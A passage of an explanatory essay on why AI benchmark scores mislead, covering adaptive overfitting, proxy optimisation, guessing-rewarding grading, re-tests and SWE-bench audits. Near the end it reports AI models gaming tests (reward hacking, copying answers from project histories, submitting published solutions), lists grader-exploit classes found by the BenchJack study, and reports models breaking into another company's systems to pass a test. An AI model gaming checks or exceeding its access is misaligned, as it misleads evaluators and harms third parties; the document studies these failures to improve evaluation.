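This is very slow growth. Going from a thousand models to a million raises it by only about 41%. But if each model may depend on earlier scores, the gap can reach the order of

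√(k ÷ n)

and the same increase in k would multiply it by about 32, if scores didn't stop at 100%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, express the difference in terms of the data needed. For a given accuracy, the number of questions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models when they are fixed in advance. With feedback and ordinary scoring, it may have to grow in proportion to the number of models.

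A simple attack on a hypothetical test shows where the larger gap comes from. The test has 10,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, half of them "yes". The attacker knows nothing about the subject and never reads the questions.

1. The attacker submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips and records the scores. Nearly all are within a point or so of 50%.
2. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, the attacker swaps every "yes" on it for "no" and every "no" for "yes". A sheet that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
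3. For each question, the attacker submits whichever answer the majority of the sheets give.

After step 2, the sheets are right about 50.4% of the time on average. Voting across all 1,000 sheets combines this small advantage on every question, so the final submission scores about 60%. Submitting only the best sheet would have scored about 51.6%. On new questions the same procedure gets 50%, because the attacker learned only about the old answers.

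The attack is a variant of one in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which throws away the below-average sheets instead of inverting them. With the numbers above, that version would reach about 57%. *The Ladder* reports a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which set the public leaderboard. The attacker's public score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. Rounding the scores hardly helps unless it is very coarse. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack.

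All the coin-flip sheets in this attack are fixed in advance and only the last submission depends on the scores, so one submission based on the scores is enough to do the damage. Honest developers also use test scores to adjust a model's settings, decide when to stop training it and combine several models. Dwork and colleagues count all of these as ways of overfitting to a test set, where the model fits the particular questions better than it fits the task.

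There are good reasons to expect less damage in practice than the worst case of √(k ÷ n). Feldman and colleagues show that the number of submissions the attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They then attacked ImageNet's test set of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, using an existing model's predictions to narrow down the likely answers. Their best attack gained only about 3% from 5,000 submissions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests.

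### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give competitors less information. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it keeps showing the old best. If the margin is one percentage point, the displayed score can change at most about a hundred times, however many models the competitor submits.

This starves the coin-flip attack. Out of 1,000 random sheets, only about seven on average will beat every earlier sheet, even with no margin at all. The attacker therefore learns something from a handful of sheets instead of from all 1,000. More generally, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

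(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

even if competitors design every submission around earlier results. With 10,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by about 13%. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later showed that adding randomness to the Ladder makes the error shrink faster as the test grows.

The guarantee puts honest competitors at little disadvantage. When Blum and Hardt re-ran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions, a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that reusing a test often does little harm, perhaps because researchers who ask only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

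Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method for developers who test their own models. It compares a model's accuracy on the training and held-out data. The developer learns only that the two are close or, if they are not, gets a figure with random noise added.

The Ladder also has limits. A competitor can collect more information by opening several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder can't help if the answers have leaked by some other route. It protects only the score's accuracy as an estimate of performance on similar questions, and doesn't correct for anything important that those questions leave out.

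### What happens to qualities that nobody scores

In the selection example, a trait unrelated to ability did not change. Such a trait can decline when raising the score uses up time or other resources it also depends on.

Economists studied this problem in workplaces first. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. They assume that the employee dislikes risk, that pay rises in a straight line with the measured results, and that effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring. Under these assumptions, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

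Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus for the measured task may be small or even zero, provided the employee is willing to put some effort into the other tasks for a fixed salary. The result weakens or reverses if work on one task makes the others easier. The employer can also avoid the conflict by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

The argument applies most directly to the people who build AI systems. If an engineering team's promotions depend on a coding benchmark, the team gains more from an hour spent on the benchmark than from an hour spent looking for rare but dangerous failures. But some work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more precisely, helps both the benchmark score and safety.

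Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply similar reasoning to the machine itself. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean that the attributes can't all increase forever. The person gives a machine a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy as much as it can.

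Their main example is a system that recommends online content. Four attributes matter equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The resource limit is that the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that none can go below zero:

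| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the overall value rise together, because the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the losses outweigh the gains and overall value falls, but the proxy keeps rising. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress and miss the decline.

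Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. How much harm this does depends on how low the minimum is. They show that the overall value eventually falls below any given level if a missing attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost as it grows.

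The proof also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine optimises it without limit. As the table shows, stopping partway can leave everyone better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two other ways to avoid the harm. The first is to require the machine to leave the attributes missing from the proxy exactly as it found them. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a real gain, but the requirement is hard to impose when nobody has a complete list of what matters. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

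Benchmarks partly fit this picture. Developers replace them, but usually because scores have saturated rather than because a neglected quality has got worse. The fixed resource limit is the least realistic assumption. A better training method can improve a model's coding and its caution at the same time, which amounts to raising the limit. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to expect neglected qualities to suffer when a developer raises one model's scores on a fixed budget. It is a much weaker guide to whether next year's model will be safer than this year's.

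Even a proxy that includes everything the designer values can lead to very bad results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* analyses a machine that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the machine must then wait about 1,000 turns before it can try again, so it averages 0.1 points a turn. If the designer mistakenly awards 5 points a turn for being at the intermediate step, the machine scores highest by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. A benchmark that gives partial credit for progress could create the same incentive if a model could collect that credit repeatedly.

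### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks discourage models from saying "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such confident, plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 20% sure of an answer therefore expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. The same holds at 5% or 1%, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs one point, the guess is worth

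0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can answer 700 correctly and would get 20% of the other 300 right by guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to those 300 and scores 70%. The second guesses on all of them, gets 60 right and 240 wrong, and scores 76%. A developer optimizing for this score will keep the second model, even if neither model has any information about how the test is scored. If each wrong answer lost one point, the first model would win by 700 points to 520.

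Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods. They doubt that adding tests for hallucination will solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

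Instead, they want existing benchmarks to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

t ÷ (1 − t)

points. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs one point. At 90% it costs nine. In each case guessing pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Some school exams use similar penalties, and the American SAT used to. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer, since a model can adjust how cautious it is instead of having to guess what the examiner wants.

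The argument about grading explains why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no learnable pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain on such facts, but it will then score lower on most leaderboards. Giving the model a search engine reduces the number of questions it has to guess at, but guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

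Guessing provably maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading, but how much this explains real models' false answers is an empirical question, because developers also train for honesty and users complain about errors. The proposed penalties are also a rough remedy. They are the same for every error on a test, so a model would lose as many points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong dose of medicine.

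## Re-tests on new questions: how much of the progress is real

In theory, years of tuning models to one test could, at worst, raise scores without adding any ability. Researchers can check whether this has happened by building a second test the same way as the first, running the same models on both, and seeing how far the scores fall and whether the ranking changes.

A fall alone is ambiguous. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts:

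old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + chance

The adaptivity gap is the part of the score difference that comes from tuning models to the particular questions in the old test. The distribution gap arises if the new questions are harder or easier than the old ones. Chance accounts for only about one percentage point in a test as large as 10,000 photographs.

Researchers can separate the first two gaps by comparing models from different years, but not by looking at a single model. Developers of later models had more past scores to learn from, so if tuning explains the fall, later models should lose the most, and extra points on the old test should correspond to smaller and smaller gains on the new one. If the new questions are simply harder, all the models' scores should fall, but their ranking should stay roughly the same.

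### Photographs

Recht and colleagues made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a popular set of very small pictures in ten categories. They drew the images from the original sources, including photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as ImageNet's. Two graduate students took the role of CIFAR-10's original labellers, and paid online workers chose the ImageNet photographs under the original instructions.

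Every model did worse on the new test images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With one guess per photograph, the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, as in the yearly contest, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new score was close to

1.11 × old score − 20.2

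so models with old scores of 70% and 80% would get about 57.5% and 68.6%. The ten-point lead grows to eleven. On CIFAR-10 each point on the old test was worth about 1.7 on the new one. Tuning to the old images should have had the opposite effect.

The remaining explanation was the difficulty of the photographs. Workers had looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked the ones that showed a particular thing, such as a breed of dog. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had picked the photographs. When an average of 73% of workers had picked each photograph, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. This 14-point swing is as large as the range of scores among nearly all the neural networks that came after AlexNet. A model's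 ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how obvious the photographs are, but its lead over another model is much more stable.

The experiment can't rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had lowered every model's score on the new questions by the same number of points, the models' order and the slope of the line would be the same.

### Prediction contests

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem that new questions may be harder than the old ones. The site randomly divides each test set into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the private part decides the winner, and its scores stay hidden until the end. Because the split is random, a large gap between the two scores is unlikely to come from a difference in difficulty.

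In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two points, and the private score was about as likely to be higher as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps, but one had a split that wasn't properly random and the other four had very little test data. One public test set contained only 90 examples.

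Roelofs and colleagues also checked the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting would matter most. In one of the four biggest contests, the public scores were about a point too high, and in another they were slightly too low. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, which suggests mild overfitting. As a rough precaution, the researchers recommend test sets of at least 10,000 examples.

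It did not analyse changes in rank. When hundreds of competitors have nearly the same score, random error alone can move someone many places, so a reshuffled leaderboard is poor evidence of overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the site, presents the problem as more serious and warns that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. However, some of its charts show contests picked for their unusually large gaps, so those charts are better evidence that overfitting can happen than that it usually does.

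In the largest contest, public and private scores were almost identical, even among the top tenth of submissions, so the gap was far smaller than the worst case. The contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. If we leave out constants, the worst-case formula in the previous section allows a gap of around 38 points for a contest of that size, and the formula for models fixed in advance allows less than one point.

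Recht and colleagues offer two explanations but found little evidence to favour either. Researchers may in effect follow the Ladder's rule, paying attention only to clear improvements. The models may also be too similar to allow much overfitting. Networks trained by the same methods on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so picking between them gives a developer few chances to exploit the quirks of a test. The coin-flip attack, by contrast, worked because its answer sheets had nothing in common.

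### School arithmetic

Language models are harder to re-test fairly, because they learn from web text that may include the test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check a new version without using any language model. In one of its 1,205 problems, a woman earns $15 an hour for 30 hours a week, and the model must work out how many weeks she must work to buy a $3,600 car.

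Zhang and colleagues tried to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Since the new test was no harder for people, a model that did much worse on it probably owed some of its old score to exposure to the old questions.

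They tested 63 models, then repeated the test with different worked examples and a different answer format in the instructions:

| Model | Old problems | New problems | Change | Change with other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
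| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |

The leading companies' best models scored almost as well on the new questions, and the largest drop was eight points. The same seven models had the top scores on both tests, with GPT-4o first each time. Rankings changed more lower down, where Math-Shepherd, a small model with special training in maths, dropped from 12th to 20th.

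Changing the instructions could affect scores more than changing the questions. A maths model from DeepSeek scored 18.7% on the old problems with the first set of instructions and 76.0% with the second. The general pattern across model families stayed similar, but the exact gap for any one model is not very reliable.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models lost very little, although their training data contained a few of the test problems. Contamination was therefore probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had also collected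 training data similar to the benchmark, or had chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8k score.

### Practising for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines models that have practised questions similar to those on a test, or learned from data their developers chose with the test in mind. This differs from contamination, in which a model has seen the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this kind of preparation acceptable, or at least unavoidable. By late 2023 developers were describing it openly in their technical reports. Some added question-and-answer exercises to the training text, and others chose their mix of training text by checking which mix raised benchmark scores.

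The study compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the extra training that makes a chatbot. It estimated how much better the newer ones did for the same amount of computing:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the compute used in training, and c is the point on the log scale where models begin to beat guessing. The slope α is the gain from more compute after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage.

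That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8k. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, either on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or on about 600,000 maths problems. The advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero, because the older models caught up. Some that had been guessing before the training gained more than ten points.

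Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show a model the answer options. Instead, the tester calculates which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under that method, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the lead came mostly from skill at multiple choice rather than from memorised answers. Removing the options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. The previous section described a developer who raises an MMLU score through practice without adding knowledge, and this experiment suggests that something similar happened across the field.

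Giving models equal practice also changed how model families compared. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the open research models Pythia. After the extra training, none of the three did better than the others for the same amount of computing. A ranking can therefore hold up on new questions of the same kind and still partly reflect which models had more practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving models the same training before comparing them. Outsiders can do this only with models they can train.

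By this method, developers' progress since November 2023 in getting more from a given amount of computing was only about a sixth as large as it had seemed. That fraction doesn't apply to AI progress as a whole, because developers kept increasing the amount of computing they used, and models that had used more still scored higher after equal practice. Practice can also teach something useful. A model that has worked through 600,000 maths problems is better at maths problems, which is a more useful skill than picking between four options. The 56 base models had at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a similar pattern in another 36 models that could already chat or follow instructions. But the study appeared in 2025, so it can't show how much of the progress since then came from practice.

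### Re-testing agents

Test designers now try to keep their questions new by adding tasks over time to benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. If each question has a date, a tester can use only those written after a model's training data ends, which rules out leaked answers. But the model may still have trained on similar questions, and this month's questions may be harder than last month's.

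Private questions also become less reliable as a test if developers keep getting scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Under the Kaggle study's rule of thumb, the contest would need a hundred times as many tasks.

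Developers can also search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. This is a sensible check for contamination, but tasks that pass it can still give a model plenty of practice for the test.

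Agents can also use shortcuts on new tasks, because they can search the web and open files while they work. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. In one task, an agent that had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers submitted a published solution, showed no sign of having tried to find its own, and got full marks. Where they could, Shao and colleagues compared an agent's score using a shortcut with its score on the same task without one. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so in the worst cases the shortcut accounted for the entire score.

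They found evidence of such problems in 67% of runs on a benchmark called Frontier Science and in a similar share of the tasks on another, AutoLab. They chose to highlight these two figures, which are not an average over all 15 benchmarks, and a language model made the initial judgements. Still, the results show that an agent's score on new questions can be badly inflated even if nothing has leaked into its training data.

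### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoided many of these problems by testing agents on work that people had already done for money. Its 240 projects are mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers, and include architectural drawings, video games, product designs and sound editing. Each has a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours, and the most expensive had cost over $10,000.

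An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

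In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of the same name scored 41.3%. The other models in its comparison scored between 18% and 21%.

The usual reasons for distrusting a score don't explain this rise well. The 230 projects used for scoring are private, their descriptions can't be found by searching the web, and people judge the work. With that many projects, random error is only about six points either way. Developers may have trained their models on similar jobs, but that training would still have taught the models to produce work a client can use, such as a floor plan.

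There are reasons to be cautious about this number. The projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work listed on Upwork, a large freelance site, and leave out anything that involves talking to the client or working in a team. The judges took 11 minutes per project on average, so they may have missed flaws that a client would find later. Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly all the work is bad, two judges who each accepted 2.5% of it at random would agree 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, which matters much more at a success rate of 41%.

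### Real ability and safety

These studies give good reason to distrust the exact level of a score, and some reason to distrust comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice. They give much less reason to think the progress is an illusion. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on new photographs, the strongest language models could solve new arithmetic problems, and the share of freelance projects that agents completed acceptably rose from almost zero to about two in five within 13 months.

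Because the high scores reflect real ability, developers can no longer offer the reassurance that their systems are too weak to do much harm. The Remote Labor Index doesn't show that the systems are safe, because its judges look at the finished work and not at everything the agent did to produce it.

Low scores can also mislead. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models began to beat guessing on MMLU only at about the size of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 practice questions, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters could do it. A chance-level score on a test of some dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release if a little extra training would raise the score, especially when anyone can download the model and do that training themselves.

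## Cases in which scores misled developers or the public

A low score can also mean that the test is faulty. In early 2026, OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing and found many faults in them.

### SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier gains had been much faster, so models seemed to be reaching the limits of their programming ability. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Three engineers had already checked each task independently in 2024, when OpenAI selected the Verified set.

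For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to produce diagrams that show the data types a programmer has declared. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`. The human programmer had made up that name, and the task description never mentioned it, so a model could produce correct diagrams and still fail.

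In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description did not specify. For example, a programmer working on SymPy, a mathematics package, had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

All these flaws make models look less capable than they are. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%. In that case, much of the apparent slowdown could have come from flaws in the test.

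But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting might have been added in about Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check for it. It had apparently learned about the setting from Django's published release notes. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise, though older models may have passed some of them too.

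OpenAI then looked for leaked answers more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and correct fix for each task, and had it prompt a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5's prompts did not give too much away. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, named the file and function that a programmer had changed in an astronomy package, and quoted a comment from the old code word for word.

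OpenAI published examples of strong recall but no count of affected tasks. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points each gained from this. OpenAI also competes on the benchmark it was auditing, although it reported the problem in its own model as readily as in its rivals'.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The benchmark's errors mattered beyond marketing because OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework. SWE-bench Verified had two faults with opposite effects. Leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is, which could lead a developer to add safeguards too early, while unfair tests make it look weaker, which is more dangerous because safeguards may then come too late. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancelled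 out.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to have longer, more realistic tasks. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. These tasks went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, then a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

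Many of the faults had also appeared in the earlier audit, such as tests that required details nobody had asked for. Some task descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This fault inflates scores, unlike most of those in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%.

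The top score suggests that something was wrong. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all those failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the first count, or 105 of the 249 in the second. Lenient tests account for at most about 30 of these passes in the first count and 69 in the second. The rest were on tasks with unfair tests or instructions. A capable model can sometimes work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, but it may also have seen the answer beforehand or found it during the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

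Still, the broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, because they were in the benchmark from the start. Even if the first leading model passed only sound tasks and the later one passed all 249 broken ones, the later model would have solved about 168 more sound tasks, a gain of 23 points. Only copied or remembered answers to the sound tasks could reduce that gain further, and OpenAI's earlier check had found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

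OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Scale's benchmark on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI called for tasks that experienced developers write specifically as tests. Bug reports and their accompanying tests make poor benchmark tasks because programmers write them for colleagues who can ask what they meant. OpenAI also warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. AI agents can now do much of the checking, so an audit that was once too expensive has become practical.

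### Full marks without solving a task

Buntz (2026) reported in April, in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had built an agent solely to get high scores. The agent attempted eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents and did not solve a single task. It still scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer.

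A fuller study, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It describes an automated tool called BenchJack and its results on ten benchmarks. BenchJack analyzes how a benchmark runs and scores a model, searches for known types of weakness, and tries to turn them into a working exploit. It must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld. It scored below 90% on AgentBench, whose tasks differ too much for one exploit to work on all of them.

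SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected many correct repairs, yet an agent that repaired nothing could pass nearly all of them. OpenAI's audit mainly found the first problem, although Wang and colleagues describe it as having found tests that wrong solutions could pass.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can interfere with it |
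| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution |
| Running submitted code | The grader executes material that the agent controls |
| Persuadable judge | The wording of an answer can sway a language model that grades it |
| Weak matching | The grader gives credit for expected words or patterns |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An agent can meet the scoring conditions without doing the task |
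| Misplaced trust | The grader believes results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can do more on the computer or the internet than the task needs |

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws can have little effect on a benchmark's scores, but one flaw in the overall design can raise an agent's score from zero to nearly perfect. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stages that ordinary software goes through.

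The team also tried to repair the benchmarks. A coding agent wrote a patch for each one, and BenchJack attacked again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified was not one of them. If a benchmark's design puts the agent and the grader in the same place, a patch closes one route and leaves others open. The four benchmarks with better designs went through three rounds of attack and repair, which brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all of them and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. A stronger attacker might still find exploits on those two that BenchJack missed.

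The Berkeley results show what deliberate cheating could achieve, but a developer's published score may still be honest. However, models sometimes cheat without being told to. The makers of a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Had it failed all those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%. Wang and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, which found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of its runs. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see how the grader worked.

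Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to try to pass.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to steal, because its rankings come from users' votes. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system, on a scale like the one used for chess players. If systems A and B have scores a and b, the expected share of votes for A is

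1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

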